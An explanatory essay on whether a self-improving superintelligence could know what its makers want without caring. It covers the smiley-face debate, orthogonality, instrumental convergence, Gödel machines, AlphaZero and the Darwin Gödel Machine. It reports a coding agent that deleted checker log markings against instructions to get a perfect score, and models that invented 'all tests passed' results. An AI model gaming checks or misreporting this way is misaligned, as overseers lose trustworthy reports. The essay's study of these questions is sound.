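# Could a superhuman intelligence know how to improve itself without knowing what its creators want?

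## The question and where it comes from

A superintelligence is an AI system that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. Since the early 2000s, some researchers have warned that a machine might reach that level by improving its own design, and then act against its makers' intentions. Critics reply that this warning contradicts itself, because a machine that understands enough to rebuild its own mind would also understand the people who built it. If the critics are right, making AI more capable will also make it do what people want, with little extra work. Otherwise, developers will have to solve that problem separately, and extra capability may make a failure worse.

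### The smiling faces

Much of the early argument was about a proposal for making superintelligent machines safe, made in 2001 by Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison. Engineers would first train fairly simple machines to recognise happiness and unhappiness in people's faces, voices and body language. They would then build this recogniser into much more intelligent machines as the source of their rewards, so that human happiness reinforced the behaviour that led to it. Hibbard called the intended result "unconditional love for all humans". Yudkowsky later quoted that phrase in *Magical Categories* (2008), at the start of a long attack on the idea.

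Eliezer Yudkowsky, then a research fellow at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence (SIAI), now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), already had a counterexample. His *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004) mentions an AI that learns to make humans smile and ends up with a goal it can satisfy by tiling the solar system with tiny smiley faces. Yudkowsky used the example against Hibbard in *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk* (2008), a book chapter he had drafted by 2006. Suppose engineers train a neural network, a program that adjusts itself to fit examples, to tell smiling faces from frowning ones. The network might classify a tiny picture of a smiley as a smiling human. If a superintelligence took its rewards from that network, "would the galaxy end up tiled with tiny molecular pictures of smiley-faces?" Yudkowsky thought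 it might. Nobody would notice the fault during development, because a weak machine can only get smiles by pleasing people.

Yudkowsky posted the draft to several email lists and asked for corrections. On 5 June 2006, under the subject line "Two draft papers", Hibbard (2006) replied that anyone able to build a superintelligence could also build a system that recognises human expressions more accurately than a person does, and that a molecular drawing would not fool it. He added that he had since replaced the 2001 proposal with a better one. In *Reply to AIRisk*, a web page from the same year, Hibbard (2006) argued that Yudkowsky contradicted himself by assuming an AI intelligent enough to control the galaxy but "so unintelligent that it cannot distinguish" a tiny smiley face from a human one.

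Yudkowsky (2006) replied the next day that Hibbard was measuring stupidity by distance from what Hibbard himself wanted. A week later, Yudkowsky refined the point by separating two meanings of "distinguish". A program can easily tell that two pictures differ by comparing their pixels, but it needs a rule to decide which pictures count as a smile, and many rules fit a finite set of examples.

*Magical Categories* calculates how many rules a learner could choose from when classifying images. A black-and-white image 256 pixels on a side has 65,536 pixels, so there are $2^{65536}$ possible images. A rule answers yes or no for each image, which gives $2^{2^{65536}}$ possible rules. Each labelled image eliminates half of the remaining rules, so a learner with no built-in preference among rules would need a label for every possible image to narrow them to one. Real learners need far fewer examples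 because their design favours some rules over others, which researchers call inductive bias. But the rule a learner favours may differ from the one its makers had in mind, and a training set of smiles, frowns, cats and boats includes no molecular smiley to reveal the difference.

Yudkowsky illustrates the danger with a story about the US Army. Researchers train a network on 50 photographs of camouflaged tanks and 50 of empty forest, and it then sorts another 100 photographs perfectly. But the Pentagon finds that it does no better than chance. The researchers had photographed the tanks on cloudy days and the empty forest on sunny ones, so the network had learned to detect the weather. Yudkowsky admits that the story may not be true, so it isn't evidence of how often such mistakes happen. It does illustrate why a larger network would not have helped, since even a planet-sized one could have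 made the same mistake with the same photographs.

In his last and best email, of 15 June, Hibbard argued that people agree closely about what counts as a human being and rely on that agreement to understand each other. He thought a sufficiently intelligent machine would learn the human consensus too, "if its reinforcement value for learning classifications is to agree with humans." By then he favoured a design, first published in 2004, in which the recogniser never stops learning and people's agreement keeps correcting it.

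Hibbard's charge of contradiction fails against the 2001 proposal. That design freezes the recogniser while the rest of the machine grows, so the grown machine could tell a smiley from a face and still collect rewards for both. Hibbard disowned the frozen version during the exchange. His objection is stronger against the 2004 design, where the recogniser improves along with everything else, but it depends on the "if" in his sentence, because somebody has to make agreement with humans the goal of the machine's learning. Yudkowsky doubted that even this would be enough, since such a machine might manufacture tiny speakers that chirp approval. A flawless concept of a human smile would not be enough either, because a machine whose only goal was to produce human smiles could understand exactly what they are and still wire real faces into permanent smiles.

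Hibbard later stopped dismissing the general worry. His *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) is mainly about unintended and harmful AI behaviour, and he gives MIRI as one of his two affiliations in it.

### No ghost in the machine

Yudkowsky thinks the smiley scenario strikes so many people as absurd because they picture someone inside the computer. His June 2008 essay *Ghosts in the Machine* retells a tutor's story about a student whose program kept printing zeroes because it printed the totals before calculating them. When told this, the student protested that the right solution was logical and that the computer should put the lines in order by itself. In Yudkowsky's view, people make the same mistake when they expect an AI to see what its programmers obviously meant. They imagine a little ghost that reads the instructions and may choose to follow them kindly. But "the program is the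 AI", he writes, and there is nothing else inside the computer to read the instructions, so programmers who want them interpreted charitably have to build the part that interprets them.

He adds that a program can still surpass the people who wrote it. Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, found better moves than its programmers could have, even though all its moves followed from their code.

One reader commented under the essay that the student was right in a way, because in a functional programming language the computer can work out the order of the steps. That is true, but only because people designed such languages to allow it. The comment also points to a limit of Yudkowsky's argument. He shows that a fast processor alone does not make a computer interpret instructions charitably, but not that this ability is hard to build or that engineers could build a superintelligence without it. Critics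 have focused on that gap. In *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip*, for example, Loosemore (2014) calls the whole family of scenarios logically incoherent.

### "While still being able to self-improve on them"

The puzzle came up again in a more general form four years after the emails, when the AI researcher Ben Goertzel published *The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea (and Why I Don't Buy It)* on 29 October 2010. The idea was that an advanced AI would probably improve itself very fast and end up with no use for people unless its design was provably "Friendly", meaning that its goals were good for humans. Goertzel thought the conclusion followed from the premises, but he rejected the premises.

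On 1 November, a post titled "What I would like the SIAI to publish" appeared on LessWrong, a forum where Yudkowsky also wrote. Alexander Kruel, who used the name XiXiDu, had already published a critical post called "Should I believe what the SIAI claims?" In the comments on the new post, he considered an AI ordered to make humans happy. It would first have to learn what humans and happiness are, he argued, and he did not think it reasonable to suppose that it would still not know that people would hate to become broccoli.

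Another commenter blamed the programmers. If they define humanity for a machine as things that look like the ones in a picture, and being happy as smiling a lot, the commenter argued, then an order to make humanity happy can be read in many disastrous ways. The commenter conceded that no human could be both stupid enough to make such a mistake and clever enough to be dangerous, but said that computers are both by default.

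Kruel was mainly bothered that his opponents seemed to believe many different pathways could take a machine past human ability, and that on every one of them it would miss the point of certain goals "while still being able to self-improve on them." That is odd, because a machine seems to need some grasp of a goal to get better at serving it. He also asked how it made sense that builders who succeed in giving the machine the drive and flexibility to act in the real world would fail at another goal "in such a blatant and obvious way".

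The other commenter answered each point. They said that people make stupid mistakes, especially when they program, and that telling a finished AI what you want is still programming. They explained the many pathways by saying that humans are not very clever, so there are many ways to outdo them. A system could, in their view, be "superhuman in ability, and still really dumb" about the things people mean but leave unsaid.

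The philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) have since argued for something close to this second answer in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*. They expect AI to combine superhuman capacities in some domains with subhuman performance in others, and to mix real insight with surprising errors even within a single domain. That makes it easy to believe a machine could have such uneven abilities. But Kruel's doubt was narrower. He was asking about a machine that can change the world dramatically, and most ways of doing that involve dealing with people, who would resist. Misunderstanding what people mean looks like a handicap in those dealings, and the forum reply does not explain why the machine would keep misunderstanding them.

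The thread also contains a different kind of answer, which is that any AI that isn't completely ignorant will know that nobody wants to be broccoli, but will do harm because it cares more about something else. For instance, it might obey a rule against thwarting human desires by changing those desires. Kruel questioned this answer too, asking why builders must make an AI care about not harming people when apparently nobody has to make it care about improving itself.

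### The terms of the argument

**Self-improvement** means a system changes its own code, training or design, or builds its successor, to perform better by some measure. A program that rewrites its own search routine to run twice as fast would count. *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, by Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues, traces the idea to I. J. Good, who proposed in 1965 that machines smart enough to make themselves smarter would find further improvements and leave human intelligence far behind.

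The first system in such a chain, the one humans write, is called the **seed AI**. LessWrong's reference entry credits the term to Yudkowsky and describes a program that starts with minimal intelligence and reaches the human level or beyond by rewriting itself many times. The distinction matters because "It would understand what we meant" might be true of the superintelligence but false of the seed, which is the system the programmers write.

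A **final goal** is what a system pursues for its own sake, and an **instrumental goal** is what it pursues because it helps with something else. The standard example is a paperclip maximiser, an imaginary AI whose final goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. Getting steel and electricity is an instrumental goal for it, and so, in a sense, is getting human bodies. In a challenge to the economist Bryan Caplan, reprinted in Caplan (2016), Yudkowsky points out that such a machine need not hate you, because you are made of atoms it can use. Self-improvement would also be instrumental, because a cleverer machine makes more paperclips. This partly answers Kruel's last question, since nobody has to add a desire for self-improvement if the final goal already gives the machine a reason for it. A machine with a modest goal that it can easily finish would have much less reason to improve itself.

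A **utility function** is a rule that gives each outcome a number, which theorists use to describe what a system pursues. *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics* describes it as a function that "encodes value for states of affairs". In *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*, Yudkowsky imagines a mindless device called the Outcome Pump, which makes high-scoring outcomes happen. A man whose mother is trapped in a burning building sets the score to rise with her distance from the building's centre. The gas main explodes and hurls her body into the sky. Distance was the device's **coded goal**, which is the goal a system actually has as a result of its programming or training, whatever anyone intended. The device did not misunderstand the man, because it cannot understand anything.

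The **orthogonality thesis** holds that nearly any level of intelligence can be combined with nearly any final goal. A paperclip maximiser, for example, could be brilliant or dim. Yudkowsky summarised it for Caplan by saying that intelligence "can be directed toward any compact goal". Caplan agreed that AIs are not automatically nice but found the rest too full of jargon to judge. The thesis is about which minds are possible, not how likely engineers are to build them.

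### Three questions in one

Kruel's puzzle runs together questions that can have different answers.

1. Could a machine that improves itself beyond the human level be ignorant of what its creators want? Hibbard thought the idea absurd. The commenter who called computers clever and stupid at once thought it quite likely.

2. Could it know what they want and not care? To care about something, in the sense that matters here, is to have it as part of what decides one's actions, and a true belief can sit in a mind without doing that. Yudkowsky takes this side, as does Rob Bensinger, who later defended it at length. In a note of May 2024 on *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*, Yudkowsky denies ever having argued that a superintelligence would find human values hard to understand or predict. The difficulty, he writes, is in getting it to value them. His emails bear him out on one point at least, since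 in 2006 he granted Hibbard that a superintelligence could tell smileys from smiles. Still, a network that files smileys under "smile" looks very much like a machine that has failed to understand something, and it is easy to see why critics took the example that way.

3. Would the process that builds the machine allow either? This was Kruel's complaint about the programmers, and the orthogonality thesis does not touch it. A machine can be possible in principle and still be one that no competent team would end up with, if whatever made it ignorant or indifferent would also have spoiled its other abilities, or would have shown up in testing while it was still weak enough to fix.

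## What counts as an improvement

Kruel found it odd that a machine might miss the point of a goal and still improve itself. How odd this is depends on what the machine gets better at and whose measure of improvement is used. Improvement in ordinary software is usually easy to judge. Yampolskiy (2015), in *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software*, counts a program as improved if it solves the same problems faster, needs less memory or makes fewer errors. But he thinks such tests work badly for a general intelligence, because a change that helps in one area may hurt performance in another. Someone or something then has to decide how much each area matters.

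One way to define improvement is by the system's own coded goal, so that a change counts if it brings about more of whatever the system in fact pursues. Skills that don't help with this don't count. Turchin (2018), in *Levels of Self-Improvement in AI and their Implications for AI Safety*, expects a self-improving AI to work this way. A paperclip maximiser would have no reason to get better at writing poetry, but it might well have reason to get better at deceiving people or building machinery. The alternative is to judge a change by how well the system would then do at many goals, including ones it doesn't have.

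### Ability across many goals

The best-known measure of the second kind comes from Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, two AI theorists who later worked at Google DeepMind. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, define intelligence as "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments", and turn the definition into a formula:

$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V_{\mu}^{\pi}$$

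Here $\pi$ is the agent, which can be anything that chooses actions based on what it has observed. Each $\mu$ is an environment, such as a maze or a game of chess. It sends the agent observations, along with numerical rewards that measure how well the agent is doing, so every environment has its own goal. $E$ is the set of all environments whose behaviour a computer could in principle calculate and whose rewards never add up to more than 1. $V_{\mu}^{\pi}$ is the total reward the agent can expect in $\mu$.

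The remaining term is a weight that halves with each extra bit of $K(\mu)$, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the environment. An environment with a 10-bit description therefore has its reward multiplied by 1/1,024, and one with a 20-bit description by about a millionth. The agent's intelligence is the sum of these weighted rewards over all environments.

Deep Blue scores very low on this measure. It earns a high reward at chess, but chess has a small weight and Deep Blue can do nothing else. Legg and Hutter rank it below a crude learner that just keeps a table of which actions have led to reward. They point out that if somebody changed the rules of chess, Garry Kasparov would still be a formidable player, while Deep Blue would be useless until people reprogrammed it.

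Nobody can calculate $\Upsilon$ exactly, because no program can work out $K$ for every environment. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011) calls it a theoretical definition, unsuitable for testing real agents directly. The weights are also open to dispute. Legg and Hutter justify them by Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports judging intelligence by decisions in many environments but rejects that justification. The choice of weights matters for Kruel's puzzle because a world with people in it probably takes a long program to describe, and if so, skill in dealing with people would hardly affect the score. That skill would raise the score much more if the measure gave more weight to the tasks humans care about.

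Legg and Hutter use rewards because an examiner can't explain a task in words to a dog, or to most machines. They admit that the test then mixes up solving a task with finding out what the task is. An agent with a high score must be good at both, so it must be good at discovering what earns rewards, which is not quite the same as discovering what the person giving them wanted. For example, a dog that gets a biscuit for every slipper it fetches may start taking the neighbours' slippers, even though its owner only wanted their own.

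A superintelligence is by definition good at intellectual tasks, and working out what somebody wants is one of them, so it is unlikely to be ignorant of people. But a machine that has only become better at its coded goal might still not understand what people want.

### Your own targets or any targets

Bensinger and Yudkowsky once disagreed in public about which of these measures Yudkowsky used. Bensinger was arguing with Kruel, who had observed that most definitions of intelligence concern the ability to achieve goals. Kruel concluded that a system that values becoming more intelligent simply values getting better at achieving its own goals. Bensinger called this a serious misunderstanding. He said Yudkowsky's definition was about achieving goals in general, which was why a system couldn't make itself more intelligent by lowering its standards.

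Yudkowsky then joined in to say that he did mean the system's own goals. He defines intelligence as the ability to hit a narrow target, and he measures the target's width by the share of possible outcomes that the system ranks at least as high as the one it gets. If only one outcome in a thousand ranks that high, the system has done something difficult. Lowering its standards wouldn't make the system count as more intelligent, because a system that accepts almost any outcome has a wide target.

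Bensinger still disagreed. He thought a person could become more intelligent by getting better at hitting targets they hate, and he didn't see why someone's intelligence should change if only their goals changed and their abilities stayed the same. Yudkowsky replied that he had meant a range of means of reaching a goal. Unlike a ground sloth, he said, he can work out how to travel by water, air or space if that is the fastest way to his destination. He also denied that becoming pickier should change anyone's measured intelligence, since one would expect them to hit about as narrow a target as before.

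The disagreement is smaller than it looks. Yudkowsky added that much of what is needed to hit one narrow target would also help with many other goals. Examples include an accurate picture of the world and a fast computer. The two measures would then usually rise together, even though they measure different things, but one proposed design shows that they can diverge.

### A machine that proves its improvements

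Jürgen Schmidhuber, a computer scientist at the Swiss research institute IDSIA, proposed a program that may rewrite any part of itself but has to prove first that the rewrite is worthwhile. He called it a Gödel machine, after the logician Kurt Gödel, whose work on statements that refer to themselves inspired it. Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, describes how it would work:

1. Programmers write the initial software. It includes a problem solver, which deals with the outside world and may be quite poor, and a proof searcher.

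2. They supply axioms, which are statements the machine may take for granted in a proof. The axioms describe the hardware, the initial software, whatever the programmers know about the environment, and a utility function $u$. A typical $u$ is the total reward the machine can expect over the rest of its life, after allowing for the cost of its own computing.

3. The proof searcher systematically generates pairs, each made up of some code that would rewrite the machine and an attempted proof about that code.

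4. It stops when it finds a proof that $u(\text{rewrite now}) > u(\text{leave the program as it is})$.

5. If there is still time to act on the proof, the machine runs the code. This can replace everything, including the proof searcher.

Leaving the program as it is means continuing to search, so the right-hand side already includes the value of any better rewrite the machine might find later. A rewrite therefore passes only if making it now is better than continuing to search. The machine doesn't have to calculate either side, as long as it can prove which is larger. Schmidhuber's example is a change that doubles the speed of part of the proof searcher. The change takes almost no time to make and helps for the rest of the machine's lifetime, so its value may be easy to prove whatever the exact utilities are.

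The makers affect the outcome by choosing $u$ and the axioms. After that, the machine compares values of $u$, and what the makers really want is not part of this test. The axioms could include facts about the makers, and the machine might prove a theorem about what they had wanted, but the theorem would influence a rewrite only if it affected the comparison of those values. The machine may replace $u$ only if the replacement is better according to the old $u$.

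Schmidhuber also mentions environments in which reward "is maximized by becoming dumb". If the best thing to do is repeat one simple action forever, as quickly as possible, the machine may delete most of its time-consuming software, including its proof searcher. This is an improvement by its own utility function, even though the machine loses nearly all its intelligence by Legg and Hutter's measure.

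The rule is too strict for practical use. Gödel showed that a consistent formal system with enough arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable, so the machine has to ignore helpful rewrites whose benefit it can't prove. Limits on time and memory would make it miss many more. But a machine that accepted changes on good evidence instead of proof could use the same comparison.

### Three machines and two changes

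Suppose three systems accept any change to themselves that raises their score. System A's score is the number of paperclips it makes, and System B's is the number of patients it cures. System C's makers also wanted it to cure patients, but they set its score to the number of files marked "cured". Doctors currently mark a file only after examining the patient, so C has to cure people to raise its score, and it does exactly as well as B.

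The makers then offer each machine two changes, one at a time. One is a faster planner, and the other is permission to edit the patient files.

| System | What its makers wanted | What it counts | Score per day now | With a faster planner | With write access to the files |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Paperclips | Paperclips | 100 | 180 | 100 |
| B | Cured patients | Cured patients | 40 | 70 | 40 |
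| C | Cured patients | Files marked "cured" | 40 | 70 | 1,000 |

All three adopt the faster planner, and they can tell that it helps without knowing what their makers wanted. General-purpose improvements like this are as useful to a machine with the wrong goal as to one with the right goal. The value of write access, however, depends entirely on the goal. It does nothing for A or B, but C adopts it, marks a thousand files a day and has no further reason to treat anyone. Telling C that its makers wanted cures would not change its choice, because C compares options by how many files get marked.

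The makers would have had no warning from the faster planner. If they had counted cures, they would have seen the number rise from 40 to 70 for both B and C.

Kruel argued that a machine needs a coherent and specific goal to judge whether a change to itself has succeeded, and he doubted that a machine whose goal was too vague to tell success from failure would work at all. He is right about the Gödel machine, which has nothing to compare unless somebody writes down a definite $u$. But C's goal is definite, and B's is harder to write because someone has to specify when a patient counts as cured and what to do about relapses. If self-improvement requires an exact measure, programmers may favour goals like C's, which are easier to specify.

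### Do most goals call for the same improvements?

The faster planner helped machines with quite different jobs. Stephen Omohundro, an AI researcher, thinks a faster planner would help with almost any goal. In *The Basic AI Drives* (2007), he argues that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will tend to model their own operation, improve and protect themselves, and acquire resources and use them efficiently. He calls these tendencies drives, and says they will be present "unless explicitly counteracted".

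He starts from what it means to have goals. In a talk on his website, Self-Aware Systems (2007), he describes a goal-driven system as one that considers its possible actions and takes those that best advance its goals. If the system can change itself, it considers that action too. Elsewhere on the site, he imagines a robot that only wants to play good chess. Once the robot can access its source code, it has a reason to study computer science and compiler design, because more efficient algorithms lead to better chess. It has a similar reason to build itself better hardware.

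Self-Aware Systems' *rational agents have universal drives* (2013) argues that a system redesigning itself in this way needs a precise model of its present design, especially of its utility function, which is the goal coded into it. System C would have to know that it counts marked files, but this part of the argument gives it no reason to find out what its makers had hoped for. It might have other reasons to do so if their hopes affected how many files it could mark.

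Some goals don't produce the drives. LessWrong Wiki's *Basic AI drives* gives as examples an AI whose goal is to use as few resources as possible and one whose goal is to be as unintelligent as possible.

Kruel argued that what counts as rational behaviour always depends on an agent's final goal. There are infinitely many ways to achieve any goal, and so infinitely many instrumental goals to choose from. An AI could work with only the resources it starts with and guard against ordinary dangers, such as a fire in its server room, without preparing for Russia to bomb the country. Kruel thought it absurd to expect a machine built to play tic-tac-toe to start by taking over the universe. He said it is far easier to make a machine that plays tic-tac-toe than one that can also take over the universe.

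Bensinger replied that instrumental goals overlap more than final ones do, because energy that serves one project can be converted to serve another. He presented this as a discovery about our world, since energy, once locked up in an organism or a computer chip, might have been useless for anything else. Machines with different goals would then have had much less reason to compete for it. We can still ask how often the same items appear on both lists, even though both are infinite. He also thought that building vast structures to collect a star's energy would be a good way to beat more humans at more games of tic-tac-toe.

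Bensinger and Kruel are each right about one of the changes in the table. The planner is useful for both curing and making paperclips, as Bensinger's argument implies. The value of editing the files depends on the goal, as Kruel objected. They really differ over how far a machine would go. Bensinger's answer about tic-tac-toe works for a machine whose goal is to win as many games as possible, but a machine whose goal is to win the current game could stop once it had won. Bensinger did say that adding a stopping condition generally makes an algorithm more complicated. That is a reason to expect some programmers to leave one out, but it hardly shows that they all would.

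Philosophers now usually discuss Nick Bostrom's version of Omohundro's idea, under the name "instrumental convergence". In this version, certain instrumental goals would help with a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. Most recent work is about power, and much of it supports only a modest claim. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) represents choices as a branching tree with an arbitrary utility function over the final outcomes. It distinguishes three strengths of convergence and shows that power is a convergent goal to different degrees, depending on how one defines power. *The Veto Variable* (2026) reports an objection by the philosopher Gallow that an agent's randomly chosen desires would bias it towards particular choices but not guarantee them. *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR*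 (2026) mentions an argument that divergence is natural too, since agents with different goals may prefer different intermediate strategies.

*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) is about the gap between wanting some of a thing and wanting all of it. Most people pursue money, but few want to rule the world. A machine might likewise want only some self-improvement. Improving takes time that it could spend on its goal, and Turchin points out that a machine with rivals or a deadline might settle for a little. Still, Kruel's original puzzle requires only that a machine have some reason to improve. If speed and a better picture of the world help with most goals, it can have that reason without having the goal its makers intended.

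### AlphaZero

DeepMind's AlphaZero, a program that taught itself board games, is an example of improvement by a coded goal. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, gave it the rules of chess but no human games. It began by playing at random against itself. A neural network produced a probability for every move in each position and an estimate of the final result. A search routine used both to try out continuations and choose a move. After each game, training adjusted the network to better match the search's choices and the actual result, scored as 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. The improved network then guided the next games.

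After four hours of training, AlphaZero was stronger than Stockfish, the 2016 computer chess champion. In a 100-game match, the fully trained version won 28 games and drew the rest. It searched only 80,000 positions a second, compared with Stockfish's 70 million. During training, it independently discovered the twelve openings that humans play most often.

AlphaZero did not need to represent what DeepMind wanted in this process. Its coded goal still matched what DeepMind wanted, because DeepMind wanted it to win and the rules of chess define winning exactly. Years earlier, Kruel had said that chess is easy to formalise because it has a clear definition of winning. So AlphaZero shows that a machine can reach superhuman skill without understanding its makers, but its goal was unusually easy to specify correctly.

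It is also a limited kind of self-improvement, because the network changed while the learning method stayed the same. Yampolskiy reserves the term "recursive self-improvement" for systems that improve their own ability to improve, and in 2015 he knew of no working example.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine

A newer system, described in *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), comes closer to that. It replaces Schmidhuber's proofs with tests. It begins with one coding agent, a program that uses a language model to read, write and run code. In each round, the system picks an agent from its archive and shows it the logs of its own test results. The agent proposes a new feature and adds it to its own code. The resulting agent attempts a set of programming tasks and joins the archive if it can still edit code. Agents with higher scores are more likely to be picked, but those with low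 scores also have a chance, because a change that lowers the score may lead to something useful later.

After 80 rounds, the best agent's score on SWE-bench, a test of repairs to real Python projects, had risen from 20.0% to 50.0%. In a separate run on Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. Among other changes, the agents had given themselves better editing tools and learned to make several attempts at a task and pick the best.

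In a comparison run, the original agent made all the changes but never benefited from them. Progress soon tapered off, which suggests that the agents in the main run were also getting better at improving themselves. Zhang and colleagues had assumed they would, because changing your own code is a coding task. That assumption may not always hold. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes a successor, the Huxley-Gödel Machine, that guides its search by how productive an agent's whole family of descendants is.

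Tests are weaker evidence than proofs, partly because they can require many trials. Turchin reports a chess programmer's estimate that confirming a 1 per cent improvement in a chess program takes more than 10,000 games. Even that may be too few, because a version no better than the old one would win at least 5,050 of 10,000 decisive games about one time in six. A test can also miss what its designers care about, and Zhang and colleagues found their system taking advantage of this.

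The researchers had noticed that the language model sometimes made up results from a tool it had never used, such as a report that all tests had passed. They ran the system again with a new score that rewarded agents for avoiding this. One agent reached 1.67 out of 2 by partly fixing the fault. Another got a perfect 2 after only two rounds of changes, without fixing the fault. This agent had removed the markings in its logs that the researchers' checker relied on, although its instructions said to leave them alone. The researchers had hidden the checking code from the agents, but the agents could still remove the markings because their own code wrote the logs.

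This is System C's second improvement in a real program. We can't tell from this case whether the agent understood that it was defeating the purpose of the exercise, and the scoring would have been the same either way. It is a single case, scored on only three tasks, and the researchers spotted the trick when they examined the changes. They report that such tricks were more common when agents could see the checking code.

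### From narrow skills to general intelligence

AlphaZero and the Darwin Gödel Machine disprove a broad version of the critics' claim, that any improvement requires knowing what the makers want. They are much weaker evidence about a machine that surpasses people at nearly everything. DeepMind trained a separate AlphaZero network for each game, and *Learning to Play* (2026) points out that a network trained for chess can't play Go well. A chess program never has to persuade anyone or guess what a customer meant, so its success doesn't show that a machine could do those things without understanding people.

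The coding agents' gains were broader. The agent developed on SWE-bench scored 28.9% on Polyglot, double the original agent's 14.2%, although it had not been developed on that benchmark. When the researchers gave both agents a newer language model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the developed agent scored 59.5% on SWE-bench and the original scored 19.0%. But these are all programming tasks, and the language model and the procedure for choosing parents and keeping the archive stayed fixed during each run. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) describes a later system, Hyperagents, that can edit its own procedure for making changes and has made gains in more than one domain. That removes one restriction, but these gains are still far from general superiority over people.

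Turchin thinks a system could start improving itself before it had general intelligence if it were unusually good at something like writing code. He considers such a system extremely dangerous because it couldn't model humans or understand their goals. The Darwin Gödel Machine has this kind of uneven skill, but it is a poor example of a system that doesn't understand people. Its agents take instructions in English and run on language models that learned from an enormous amount of human writing. Unlike AlphaZero, they began with a good deal of information about people, yet one of them still raised its score by making a change that its instructions ruled out.

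## What it is to know what the creators want

Whether the coding agent that removed the markings knew what the researchers wanted depends on what we mean by knowing that. Suppose the directors of a hospital build an AI system to run it, and tell the system to "make the patients well". Knowing what they want could mean knowing any of these five things:

1. The literal wording. If the system sedates a man who has refused an operation, operates anyway and cures him, it has done what the words say.

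2. The intended meaning. The directors were talking about the people in their own hospital, and they took it for granted that patients could refuse treatment. Anyone who heard the instruction in context would understand this.

3. The written objective. Engineers need something the system can measure, so their design document tells it to maximise the share of patients with no symptoms 30 days after admission. It could do this by turning away people who are hard to cure.

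4. Present approval, which is what the directors would agree to if somebody described a plan to them today. They would reject turning sick people away. They might approve a vaccination campaign in the town, although nobody had thought of one when they gave the instruction.

5. Reflective endorsement, which is what they would support if they knew all the relevant facts, had heard the best arguments and had as long as they liked to think. It would cover questions such as how much pain is worth bearing for another month of life, or whether one heart transplant should come before fifty hip replacements.

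A system could know the wording, the meaning and the written objective, because the directors know them and can explain them. But the directors have never worked out how to compare the transplant with the hip replacements, so the system couldn't look up the answer or get it by asking, though a very capable one might find it before they do. There may be no single answer if the directors' conclusion would depend on which argument they heard first.

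The man with the Outcome Pump, whose mother was trapped in a burning building, has the same difficulty. Yudkowsky asks whether he would accept her rescue if it killed the family dog, a convicted murderer, or two murderers. He also asks whether the man would accept it if she had only eighteen months to live and the rescue destroyed every copy of a Bach fugue. The man has probably never considered most of these choices, yet his wish depends on them. Yudkowsky concludes that there is "no safe wish smaller than an entire human morality".

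The story also includes a crude attempt to use present approval. The Outcome Pump has a Regret Button and avoids outcomes in which the user presses it. After the explosion, the man doesn't press the button, but only because a burning beam crushes him before he can reach it.

Kruel once argued that an AI meant to be generally intelligent must either work as intended or fail to be generally intelligent. Bensinger replied that "working as intended" is a simple phrase with "a monstrously complex referent." The phrase doesn't distinguish what programmers want from the objective they wrote down, and their code may match neither. A system can also work as intended in some ways and not in others. The hospital's system might diagnose illnesses better than any doctor, as its makers hoped, and still turn people away.

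### Wants that people have not formed yet

People can be just as unsure about much smaller matters. *Beyond expert users* (Saracay, Schmidt and Guestrin, 2026) gives the example of someone buying a first pair of hiking boots who has never heard of lug depth, a feature of the sole that affects which ground is safe to walk on. Asking this person what lug depth they want is useless until somebody explains it.

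The researchers had 25 people imagine shopping for a sweater and asked each of them about ten features, such as price, neckline and material. They could answer right away or first ask for examples or an explanation. All 25 asked for help with at least one feature. People stated a preference 85% of the time after asking for examples and 75% of the time after asking for an explanation. *AcCoRD* (2026), a test of how well AI agents work with users, includes "triggered" preferences, which users form only after the agent shows them a relevant fact, so direct questions can't bring them out.

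The sweater shoppers may already have had a taste that the examples revealed. It is harder to believe that a preference between the transplant and the hip replacements already existed. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) criticises the common practice of representing human values by a single number for each outcome. It suggests modelling how people construct preferences from several values, which may have no common scale. If the directors construct their preferences this way, the system would be looking for a number that doesn't exist yet.

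### Meaning and preference

If a machine understands English, its makers could perhaps just tell it to satisfy their preferences and let it find out what those are. Bensinger compared this proposal with two others in 2013. Under this one, programmers would solve the problem of meaning in general, so that the machine understands any instruction, and then tell it to satisfy human preferences. Alternatively, they could solve the problem of preference in general and program the machine to discover human preferences directly, or they could work out human preferences themselves and write them in.

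Bensinger thought that getting a machine to understand the instruction "Be Friendly!" fully was probably at least as hard as programming Friendliness into it. He suggested that understanding meaning in general might be ten thousand separate problems, and that it might also include the problem of preference. A machine can't interpret "well" without some idea of what people value about health. Without that, it couldn't tell whether a permanently sedated patient who feels no symptoms counts as "well".

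Language models have since learned to follow ordinary instructions without anyone solving the general problem of meaning, so this part was easier than Bensinger feared. But a machine can understand "do what we would endorse after full reflection" without knowing what we would endorse, just as a chess beginner can understand "play the best move" without knowing which move is best.

### Predicting people

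A machine could also learn from what people do. Developers already train large statistical models to predict which of several options people will choose. *From Weights to Words* (2026) points out that such a model stores what it has learned as numbers, which people can't easily read or correct. It proposes attaching a label in ordinary language to each dimension along which the model compares options. In experiments with 450 people judging moral dilemmas and 449 judging films, letting people give feedback in words made them consistently more willing to endorse what the model had inferred about them, and could also make its predictions more accurate.

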